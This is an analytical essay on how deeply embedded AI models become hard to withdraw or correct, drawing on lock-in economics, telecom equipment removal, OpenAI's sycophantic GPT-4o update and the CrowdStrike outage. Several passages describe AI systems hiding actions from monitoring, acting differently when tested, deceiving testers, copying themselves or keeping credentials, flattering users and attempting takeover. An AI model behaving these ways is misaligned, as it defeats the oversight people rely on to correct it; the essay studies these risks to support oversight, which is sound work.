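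Outside checks can find faults that a company has missed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

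## Past lock-in and the thresholds past which withdrawal stops being an option

The hospital's AI model became hard to remove through several separate decisions, though nobody intended that result. One manager bought the model, another let the secretaries go, and the record system's programmers rewrote their code to suit the model. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how separate choices like these can commit people to one technology. Their work helps to locate the point at which withdrawing an AI model stops being an option.

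### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled two technologies, A and B, which both improve as more people adopt them. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment. Half of them, the R users, naturally prefer A. The other half, the S users, prefer B. Their payoffs from A and from B are

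$$\text{R users: } \; a_R + r\,n_A \;\text{ or }\; b_R + r\,n_B \qquad\quad \text{S users: } \; a_S + s\,n_A \;\text{ or }\; b_S + s\,n_B$$

Here a and b are what A and B are worth to the user with no other adopters, the two n's count the people who have already adopted each one, and r and s are what each earlier adopter adds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short guide to the mathematics, gives the conditions under which one side wins for good:

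$$\text{A wins if } \; n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}, \qquad \text{B wins if } \; n_B - n_A > \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}$$

Under the first condition, even users who prefer B choose A. Every newcomer then adds to A's lead, so the condition continues to hold.

Suppose hospitals are choosing between two AI systems. Each hospital gets 10 points from the system it prefers, 5 from the other, and 2 more for every hospital that already uses the system it picks, because popular systems connect to more software and more staff know them. A system wins once its lead exceeds (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, so a lead of three hospitals is enough. One possible run is:

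| Hospital | Prefers | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Chooses | Total for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | B | 11 | 12 | B | 3 and 2 |
| 6 | A | 16 | 9 | A | 4 and 2 |
| 7 | A | 18 | 9 | A | 5 and 2 |
| 8 | B | 15 | 14 | A | 6 and 2 |

The two systems had equal chances of winning before any hospital chose, and the first hospital's choice alone raised A's chance to two-thirds. The eighth hospital would have preferred B but chooses A, and so will every hospital after it.

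A subsidy of just over 1 point would have persuaded the eighth hospital to choose B. If the government had waited until 20 more hospitals had joined A, it would have needed a subsidy of more than 41 points to persuade a hospital that prefers B to choose it. This is why Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once a market has locked in.

Lock-in depends on the benefits of popularity continuing to grow. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if those benefits level off. They can also share it if popularity makes a technology more expensive, as with hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken. In Arthur's model, users never switch technologies after choosing one.

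Competition between AI providers has not looked much like the run above. Customers can evidently abandon one popular model for another, since Meta's open models dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten within a year and the Pentagon replaced Claude.

The model fits the choice between AI and human work better. If A is AI and B is a team of secretaries, each hospital that gives up its secretaries makes it harder for other hospitals to keep theirs, because colleges stop training secretaries and software firms stop updating dictation programs. A hospital that has always preferred human secretaries may eventually be unable to find any.

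### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) brought into economics. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, describes three conditions that David thought could lock a technology in: its parts have to fit together, it gets cheaper as more people use it, and the investment is hard to undo. In the case of QWERTY, typists' skills had to fit the keyboards in offices, training was cheaper for the common layout, and people who had learned one layout did not want to learn another.

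In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes settled on the QWERTY layout in 1873 because it stopped his machine's typing bars from jamming. Remington mass-produced about 1,000 of these machines. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, and teachers taught it. August Dvorak's 1932 layout, reportedly 35 per cent faster, never displaced QWERTY.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that nobody had shown QWERTY to be a costly mistake. They doubted the evidence for Dvorak's speed and argued that lock-in is a problem only if it keeps people from something better. Kay (2013) went further in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

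These critics have a good case against the claim that markets often settle on bad technology, but they don't show that good technology is easy to remove. If doctors discovered that QWERTY damaged people's hands, typists would have to learn a new layout even if QWERTY had been the best choice in 1873. Likewise, an AI model can be the right purchase for a hospital and still be hard to withdraw if it proves dangerous.

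In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. When a technology is new, people can easily control it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to control. Claude Fable 5 was still easy to control when Anthropic withdrew it, but the company and the government could not agree on how dangerous it was.

### Six years of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

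Governments sometimes remove a technology after people have come to depend on it. The United States has spent years removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from its telephone and internet networks because officials consider it a threat to national security. A 2020 law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment.

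The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows how slowly this went. The FCC approved cost estimates of 4.98 billion dollars, but Congress initially provided only 1.9 billion. Carriers had a year from their first payment to finish. Fierce Network reports that in October 2023 the FCC gave several of them another six months because of the funding shortfall. Congress authorised the missing 3.08 billion dollars in December 2024, and most carriers received a new deadline of 8 May 2026.

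By 15 June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The jump suggests that full funding and a deadline helped, though they came too close together to separate their effects. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that a week before the deadline, the FCC gave 26 companies more time because of problems such as supply-chain disruption and slow permits. One larger carrier, Level 3, has until May 2027.

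About six years after the law, 42 per cent of the projects were finished. That figure may understate progress, because a carrier can certify a project only when all the covered equipment is gone, and some unfinished projects may have had only a few masts left.

### What AI shares with removable technologies

Four things helped the FCC: carriers could buy substitutes from other manufacturers, the government paid for the work, there was a deadline, and only two companies had made the equipment being replaced. AI users have some of these advantages.

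AI customers usually have substitutes, often better than any the carriers had, because they can reach a rival model over the internet without putting up a new mast. However, a rival model that has the same fault can't serve as a substitute.

No government appears to have set up a fund to compensate users of a withdrawn AI model. A hospital that had to leave its provider would have to pay the 56,000 euros in the earlier budget from its own funds, and it might delay the move as long as it could, as the carriers did while they were short of money.

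Governments can easily set deadlines for removing AI. The Pentagon missed its deadline for removing Claude by only a few weeks, while the carriers missed theirs by much longer.

Having few producers makes withdrawal easier only for hosted models, because users can copy an open-weight model but not a Huawei antenna. Equipment is also easier to inspect. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused to let inspectors onto its premises. Inspectors trying to find every copy of a model would not know which premises to visit.

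Removal programmes also need a way to handle uses that have no substitute. When governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they exempted essential uses, such as some asthma inhalers. The Pentagon's exemptions for "mission-critical activities" served a similar purpose. Exemptions make a removal bearable for the users who would suffer most. They work well when harm is proportional to the amount still in use, since a few inhalers then hardly matter, but badly if one remaining connection to a faulty AI model is enough to let an attacker in.

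The carriers also kept the old equipment running until the new equipment arrived. Users of a dangerous AI model may have to stop using it before a replacement is ready.

### The cost threshold and the time threshold

Withdrawal can stop being an option in two ways. It fails on cost when the withdrawal loss, L, is greater than the harm that withdrawal would avoid, V. It fails on time when the time to withdraw the model is longer than the time the harm takes to arrive:

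$$L > V \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_{\text{withdraw}} > T_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose a group of hospitals uses one model in several systems, such as those for letters, appointments and pharmacy orders. Researchers report a fault that would let thieves copy all the group's patient records through any one of them. The group expects an attack in ten days and thinks it would cost 2 million euros. Disconnecting nine systems out of ten would not prevent the theft, because the thieves need only one.

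The group could withdraw the model by moving one system a day to its fallback, losing 50,000 euros of work on each. Or it could cut off all the systems within an hour, before the fallbacks were ready, and lose 150,000 euros on each.

| Connected systems | Orderly withdrawal | Sudden cut-off | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days, 0.25 million euros | 0.75 million euros | Withdraw in an orderly way |
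| 12 | 12 days, 0.6 million euros | 1.8 million euros | Cut everything off at once |
| 20 | 20 days, 1 million euros | 3 million euros | Neither in time nor at a reasonable cost |
| 50 | 50 days, 2.5 million euros | 7.5 million euros | Neither |

As the group connects more systems, orderly withdrawal crosses the time threshold first. It takes too long with more than ten systems, although it would still be worth the money with up to 40. With 11 to 13 systems, the group can withdraw in time only by accepting the higher cost of a sudden cut-off. With 14 or more, an orderly withdrawal is too slow and a sudden one costs more than the attack.

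No manager would notice this happening, because the fourteenth system might be a tool for ordering bed linen that works perfectly. The group could raise the threshold by preparing its fallbacks in advance. If that let it disconnect two systems a day, orderly withdrawal would be fast enough for up to 20 systems.

The withdrawals described so far took from one evening for Fable to about seven months for Claude at the Pentagon, and the Huawei and ZTE programme is still unfinished. All of these would be fast enough for a harm that builds up over decades, but even Fable's withdrawal might be too slow for an attack that takes an hour.

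### Why no level of adoption marks the cost threshold

The cost threshold depends on the danger as much as on how widely people use AI. If each system costs c to cut off, the largest number of systems that the group can sensibly disconnect is V/c. With c at 150,000 euros, that gives:

| Harm avoided | Most systems worth cutting off |
|---|---|
| 100,000 euros | 0 |
| 2 million euros | 13 |
| 200 million euros | 1,333 |

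A hospital group with 20 connected systems is therefore past the threshold for the theft in the example, but far below the threshold for a fault that might kill patients in every ward. A statistic such as the share of firms that use AI can't show whether a country has passed the threshold, because the threshold depends on the danger.

People also have to act before they know how large the danger is. If the group thinks the fault report has only a one in ten chance of being right, the expected harm falls from 2 million euros to 200,000, and it is worth cutting off only one system. Later evidence could make the same withdrawal worthwhile again, though by then there may be less time left. If the danger could kill millions of people, almost any loss from withdrawal would be acceptable unless the withdrawal itself would kill people on a similar scale, and the time threshold would then matter most.

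The threshold also depends on who pays. The notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* give the usual rule that private users stay with an old technology unless the present value of the gain from leaving exceeds the switching cost. Suppose patients would bear 1.5 million of the 2 million euros in harm from the theft and could not reclaim it from the hospitals. Managers who considered only their own budgets would then count 500,000 euros of harm and cut off at most three systems. If the government paid 100,000 euros towards each disconnected system, they would be willing to cut off ten. The FCC's payments had the same effect on carriers, which bore the cost of removal while everyone shared the national security benefit.

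### When the way back differs from the way in

A state shows hysteresis if undoing its cause isn't enough to undo the state. Suppose secretaries cost a hospital 100,000 euros a year, and it replaces them when the price of AI falls to 90,000. The price then rises to 110,000. The hospital would prefer the secretaries if it still had them, but recruiting and training a new team would cost the equivalent of another 20,000 a year, so it will go back only if AI costs more than 120,000. At 110,000, one hospital may use AI while its neighbour employs secretaries, only because each did the same last year.

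Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a mathematical model in which human skill behaves like this. They borrow the name from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In their version, better AI destabilises human skill. Let H be people's capability, from 0 to 1, D the share of tasks they delegate to AI, and K the capability of the AI. Then

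$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)\,D(1-D) + \delta\,D^2(1-D)$$

The first equation describes how skill changes. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to how much they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again.

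In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (governed by γ) and when others delegate (governed by δ).

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose all their skill and delegate everything. The outcome depends on where they start. At a K of 0.9, people who start with a capability of 0.95 and 2 per cent of their work delegated keep their skill, while those who start with a capability of 0.05 and 95 per cent delegated stay dependent.

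The hysteresis comes from the second equation. AI could improve until everyone depends on it, then get much worse, with K falling from 1 to 0.3. People with no skill left would still delegate everything, because even bad AI would be better than they are.

### How much rests on assumed numbers

Park and colleagues put the critical AI capability at about 0.85. In their simulation, human capability stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at an AI capability of 0.85 and only 0.16 at 0.90.

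This threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation and occasional AI failures. In the two equations alone, full skill stops being stable only when K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random events that push people into dependence early. The starting point also matters, because the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their work. From there, with the same baseline rates, the equations lead to dependence at a K of 0.85 even without random events. The simulation also uses a setting for the scope of AI, 0.7, that does not appear in the printed equations. When Park and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, the threshold moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

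It is also hard to say what an AI capability of 0.85 means in practice. Park and colleagues divide a model's scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by human experts' scores. On that scale, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. But a model that scores nearly as well as a doctor on a medical exam can't do nearly all of a doctor's job. Park and colleagues accept that such figures are upper bounds.

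The evidence for the forgetting rates is thin. Park and colleagues estimated each rate from a single result, and a rate can always be chosen to fit one result. One of these results was the drop in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, which may have had other causes. For pilots, they treated a 38 per cent failure rate on certain tasks as a 38 per cent loss of capability. Their best test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits these 102 scores well with only three parameters, but many other things changed in schools over those years, and fitting a gradual decline does not provide evidence of a sudden collapse. They call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

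Their claim of slow recovery is weaker still. They write that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries without AI to recover. Their appendix puts the time from no skill to half of full skill at about 2,000 time units, whereas the main text gives 28 to 78, depending on ε. Anyone can check this, because D is zero once the AI has gone, and the first equation then has an exact solution:

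$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\!\left(\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right) \approx 92$$

with α at its baseline of 0.05. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which describes the very slow first steps and ignores the fact that learning speeds up as people improve. If a time unit is a month, people who had delegated everything for ten years would be back to half of full capability in about five and a half years.

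In the model's equations, capability recovers about as fast as it is lost. With full delegation, it falls from 0.95 to 0.05 in 98 time units, and without AI it climbs back in 113. People in this model stay trapped because they keep delegating, so a complete withdrawal would let them recover, though they would have to get through the years before their capability returned. This simple model may be too optimistic, since it leaves out the offices, supervisors and experienced colleagues that a new secretary would need.

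The results on practice are more useful, at least as a warning. At a K of 0.9, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92 per cent more skill, but people still kept less than a third of full capability. To keep more than half, they had to do 40 per cent of tasks without AI. If the real figures were similar, the hospital's drill of one day a month would test its fallback but do little to maintain its doctors' skills.

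### When nobody checks the work

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes another way for people to get stuck, in which they keep using AI even as its results get worse. The central choice is whether to check what the AI produces. Suppose two hospitals often treat each other's patients and rely on each other's AI-written letters. Hila leaves the payoffs as letters, but they might be:

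| | Second hospital checks | Second hospital doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital checks | 4 each | 1 for the first, 5 for the second |
| First hospital doesn't check | 5 for the first, 1 for the second | 2 each |

Each hospital gains a point by not checking, whatever the other does, because it saves its doctors' time. But if neither checks, they get 2 points each instead of the 4 they would get if both checked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

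Hila then revises Arthur's payoff for adopting a technology. If n people take the easy path of delegating, each of them gets

$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + r\,n$$

where P is the quality of the results, C the effort they take, and r the benefit from doing what others do. In Arthur's model, popularity only makes a technology better. Here P eventually falls as n rises, because unchecked errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Users may stay all the same, because leaving is expensive and anyone who checks carefully falls behind those who don't.

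The two 2026 models therefore lead to different remedies. Park and colleagues want people to practise without AI. Hila wants groups to agree on standards for checking, and institutions to enforce them. In the example, a fine of 2 points for not checking would be enough, because it would cut the payoffs for not checking from 5 and 2 to 3 and 0, below the 4 and 1 for checking.

Hila does not estimate any of the quantities in the model, so it gives no level of adoption to watch for. The idea still matters for both thresholds. If hospitals stop checking letters, they find faults later and have less time to withdraw the AI model before the harm occurs. They will also underestimate the harm, because nobody has counted the errors, and may keep an AI model they would have withdrawn after a careful audit.

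## Whether losing the ability to withdraw AI means losing the ability to correct it

A hospital group past both the cost threshold and the time threshold can no longer sensibly withdraw its AI model, but somebody may still be able to repair the model while it stays in use. If so, losing the option to withdraw matters less than it seems. The argument that it matters a great deal has three premises and a conclusion:

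1. Withdrawal is the correction that works when nobody understands the fault.
2. The more deeply people build AI into their work, the more it costs to withdraw.
3. Other corrections, such as patches and filters, either rely on withdrawal as a last resort or fail in the same cases.
4. Building AI more deeply into people's work therefore reduces their ability to correct it.

The premise about losses from withdrawal is the least controversial, though the losses depend more on the fallback than on how much people use the model. The hospital in the earlier example uses its model equally heavily with or without a tested standby, but the standby reduces its losses from 8,400 letters to 600. Testing the other two premises requires looking at how companies have fixed faults.

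### How OpenAI reversed a flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,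 wrote on Tuesday that all free users had the old version back and paying users would follow.

The main objection to the argument that losing the ability to withdraw AI means losing the ability to correct it is that a heavily used model can still be easy to correct. When ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, OpenAI could change the model's behaviour for all of them from one place. If each user had run a separate copy, each would have had to install the fix. Having so many users also helped OpenAI notice within days a problem its own tests had missed.

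OpenAI used the system prompt to limit the damage overnight, but it then withdrew the faulty version as well, as the third premise would predict. It did this before it had a full explanation. At first it blamed the weight it had given to immediate thumbs-up ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). By 2 May, it had a longer account, which it still called an early assessment. It had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new reward signal (a score used in training) based on users' ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

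Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. The user trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because people tend to enjoy flattery. It also relied on users' approval, which had probably helped cause the problem in training.

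### How a central channel can spread a fault

A company that can update all its customers' software can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, watches for attacks on customers' computers and regularly receives new detection rules over the internet. These rules are not an AI model, but CrowdStrike distributes them centrally, much as a provider updates a hosted model.

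According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty file of rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Even so, the file crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. Television stations went off air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

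CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules that had 21 fields when Falcon supplied only 20 values to match against them. In tests, and in four earlier rules that had worked in March and April, the last field accepted anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules required something specific in that field. Falcon then tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. The program that checks new files had approved the rule because it was built on the assumption that all 21 values would be present.

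Reverting the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so an affected machine could crash again before downloading the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to download it. By 29 July the number of Falcon installations online was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level, within the normal weekly variation.

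An update can even destroy the means of sending another one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, describes such a case in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new battery software that overwrote the software for pointing its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and the mission ended.

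A hosted AI model is safer in this respect, because a provider can normally load the old version however badly the new one behaves. That might change if the provider's engineers needed the faulty model to operate their own systems.

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, but it sent these rules to everyone at once. It now sends them to a small group first. If it had started with 1 per cent of the affected machines in July and waited for the first crashes, about 80,000 devices would have failed instead of eight million. Staging would have helped OpenAI less, because the small group that tried its update liked it.

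CrowdStrike now also lets customers choose when to accept new rules, which protects them from bad updates but delays good ones. Customers who pin a model version face the same trade-off. A new system prompt in ChatGPT does not affect a hospital that uses a pinned model through the API. The hospital will also want to test any corrected version before switching to it, so the customers who have built a model most deeply into their work may be among the last to receive a correction.

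### Faults that patches leave in place

If nobody has noticed a fault, such as errors in the letters that the hospital's doctors no longer check, nobody can patch it or would withdraw the model because of it. Routine retirement does remove the old model's unknown faults, but the replacement presumably has unknown faults of its own.

If several providers' models share a fault, each provider has to patch its own, and customers gain nothing by switching between them until then. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may occur together when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Users would then have to rely on people or older software. Losing its secretaries therefore makes the hospital less able to correct a shared fault in its AI, even if it can choose among five providers.

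The argument is strongest for a model that conceals its fault. Suppose a model gives careful answers when it detects a test and careless ones otherwise. The developer retrains it until it passes 1,000 tests. The model may now be careful all the time, or it may have become better at recognising tests, and the developer cannot tell which from the scores. Withdrawal avoids this problem because a provider that refuses all requests need not know what the model would have answered. However, a model capable of resisting might also have copied itself elsewhere or obtained credentials that still work.

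Copies outside anyone's control, such as a fraudster's copy of an open-weight model, can't be withdrawn or corrected, so the only defences left are outside the model, such as faster browser updates.

The third premise is therefore partly right. Patches do fail in these cases, but withdrawal also fails for unnoticed faults and uncontrolled copies. Withdrawal has its clearest advantage over patching when people have noticed a fault but can't explain it, or can't be sure they have fixed it. Such faults may be rare, but they could include the most harmful ones.

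Suppose a model has 100 faults. The provider can patch 90 ordinary ones if users report them, but it doesn't understand the other ten and can remove them only by withdrawing the version that contains them. While few people use the model, users report 78 of the ordinary faults. The provider patches those and withdraws the version to remove the other ten. Later, when many people depend on the model, users report all 90 ordinary faults and the provider patches them, but it can no longer withdraw a version. The number of corrected faults rises from 88 to 90. If each ordinary fault does 10,000 euros of harm and each of the other ten does a million, the uncorrected harm rises from 120,000 euros to 10 million.

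### Models that fall into each combination

Since withdrawal is itself a correction, the useful comparison is between withdrawing a model and repairing it while it stays in use:

| | Someone can repair it in use | Nobody can repair it in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can withdraw it** | Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off and brought back with a new classifier | Tay, the toxic chatbot that Microsoft took down |
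| **Nobody can withdraw it** | GPT-4o in 2025, which OpenAI made less flattering in April but could not get users to give up in August | Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose copies are beyond its developers' reach |

Two of these entries are matters of degree. Microsoft might have repaired Tay if it had spent longer trying, and OpenAI did remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months after the failed attempt.

In April OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o, and people kept using the model with hardly any change to how they worked. In August it tried to withdraw the model itself. ChatGPT's large audience helped OpenAI notice the fault in April but made the model harder to remove in August. A company may thus still be able to withdraw a bad update when, in practice, it can no longer withdraw the model. This is reassuring if the fault arrived with the latest update, but not if earlier versions had it too.

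### Whether there is a last chance to correct AI

OpenAI could try again after its failed update. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers would get no second attempt with a sufficiently powerful AI, because if it were able to kill everyone and its goals turned out to be wrong, nobody would be left to fix it. People who discuss AI risk call the first attempt at such a system the "first critical try".

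Yudkowsky argues that developers can learn beforehand only from systems too weak to kill them, and that a system may behave differently once it could kill them. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

If he is right, the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about whether anyone could withdraw such a system. Anthropic stopped Fable within hours, but Fable did nothing to prevent it. A shutdown procedure would be like the Viking lander's update channel, a sensible precaution that is useless against a fault that disables it. Withdrawal would be useful mainly for stopping before the critical try.

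Critics reply that developers will reach that point through many smaller steps and can correct mistakes along the way. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, notes that people still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that attempts to take over. He adds that people sometimes get hard things like the moon landing right the first time by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. Another critic, Sam Marks, expects AI systems to try deception before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

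Gradual progress in AI doesn't fully answer the claim. As a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* puts it, people must still generalise from failures they can observe to one that "kills the observer". The dispute is largely about how much the lessons from the early failures carry over. It also depends on what a failure would look like, because developers could survive and correct a model that cheats on its tasks but doesn't seek power. A review on the legal site Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system.

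The critics' reply depends on withdrawal more than Yudkowsky's argument does, because deployment is a series of correctable steps only if people can go back a step when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer catches a model deceiving its testers, but hospitals, banks and the developer's own engineers can no longer manage without the model. The developer may then patch the deception it has found, keep the model running and use it to help build the next one. The steps would become one long attempt, and the critics would lose much of their reason for optimism.

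### Losing control without a fault to correct

Both sides of that dispute are talking about failures, though they disagree about how bad the first one would be. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control without any single failure.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people's interests, though imperfectly. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also have to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who could refuse an order. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell. If AI does the work instead, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence may weaken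 too. The nearest existing example is a state that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' cooperation.

Influence lost in one area can be hard to regain through another. If people lose their wages to AI, for instance, the government could support them by taxing AI companies. Citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer relied on their work.

In this account, every model might do exactly what its users ask, leaving no fault to patch and no incident to prompt a withdrawal. Switching providers would not reduce dependence on AI, just as it did not for the Pentagon. People would have to correct the role they had given AI, probably by taking back some of the work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and students to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. People's ability to do the work without AI could therefore shrink while AI still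 looks easy to withdraw.

The argument rests on forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and similar ones for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower anyone permanently, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic way back remains. The ability to withdraw AI would be part of a way back, provided that people still had the political power to order the withdrawal.

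*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related process in which smaller disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. It places much of the remedy outside the models, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs, neither of which engineers can fix with a software update.

### Limiting what a model can do

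Between patching a model and withdrawing it, users can restrict what it is able to do. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research recommend looking at three things that people can control without understanding the model's inner workings:

- **Deployment context** is what the model is for and where it works. The same model poses a greater risk when it calculates chemotherapy doses than when it tidies up emails.
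- **Affordances** are the means it has of affecting the world, such as an email account or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are what it may do with those means. The hospital's model might be allowed to write an email but not to send it.

The advice is to give a model only the affordances and permissions that its task requires, and to check whether a failure could spread to connected systems. This weakens the first premise, because removing a permission works even when nobody understands the fault. If the hospital's agent starts booking strange appointments, an administrator can stop it from booking but let it keep drafting letters, which is less disruptive than withdrawing the whole agent. Blocking bookings doesn't help if the harm is in the letters, such as a wrong dose that a tired doctor signs off.

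Stix and colleagues also classify losses of control by their severity and by their persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Interrupting it requires stopping both the system from doing more harm and the harmful process it has already started. CrowdStrike's failure was not an AI incident, but it shows the difference. The company reverted the faulty file in 78 minutes, while customers needed days to get their computers working. Withdrawing a system quickly can therefore still leave most of the damage to repair.

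A review of 130 publications found 12 scenarios concrete enough to compare. Eight involved great damage that people could eventually contain, and the other four ended in human extinction. But the review used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so its graph could not have shown a costly disaster that was easy to stop.

They doubt that restrictions will hold for long, because companies and governments gain by giving AI more access. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has enough access and ability that one malfunction could cause a loss of control. This argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any outcome is. They also call loss of control a "creeping problem", because people may be unable to identify when it happened. That description fits gradual disempowerment, although the playbook excludes human disempowerment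 from its scope.

### Which measures of withdrawal carry over

Some of the quantities that describe how easily people can withdraw a model also describe how easily they can correct it:

| Measure | Does it bear on correction? |
|---|---|
| Residual use | Yes. A provider that cannot stop a copy usually cannot patch it either. |
| Overlap between old and new versions | Yes. Users can escape a faulty update only while the previous version is available. |
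| Agents with a known owner, and the time to revoke their access | Yes. Both affect how quickly someone can cut a permission. |
| Human fallback | Yes, for faults that all the available models share. |
| Time to withdraw | Partly. It indicates how fast a provider can act, but not how long a repair takes to develop. |
| Withdrawal loss | Partly. It matters when a patch would not work or nobody could trust it. |
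| Switching cost and substitutability | Partly. A rival helps only if its model lacks the fault. |
| Adoption rates and revenue | Hardly. A hosted model with 500 million users may be easier to repair than an open one with 500. |

The argument's conclusion therefore holds for some kinds of integration but not others. If a hospital lets its staff go, gives agents permanent credentials or waits until the old version is gone, the AI becomes harder to correct as well as to withdraw. If more people use the same hosted model, its faults may become easier to correct, at least those that somebody can recognise and repair.

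Withdrawal and repair both depend on someone noticing the fault, and none of these measures covers how long that takes. It took about two days for OpenAI's flattering update and 11 or 12 days for the thefts made with Drift's tokens. The hospital could measure its own delay by putting known errors into a few draft letters, recording how long doctors take to report them, and removing any they miss before the letters go out.
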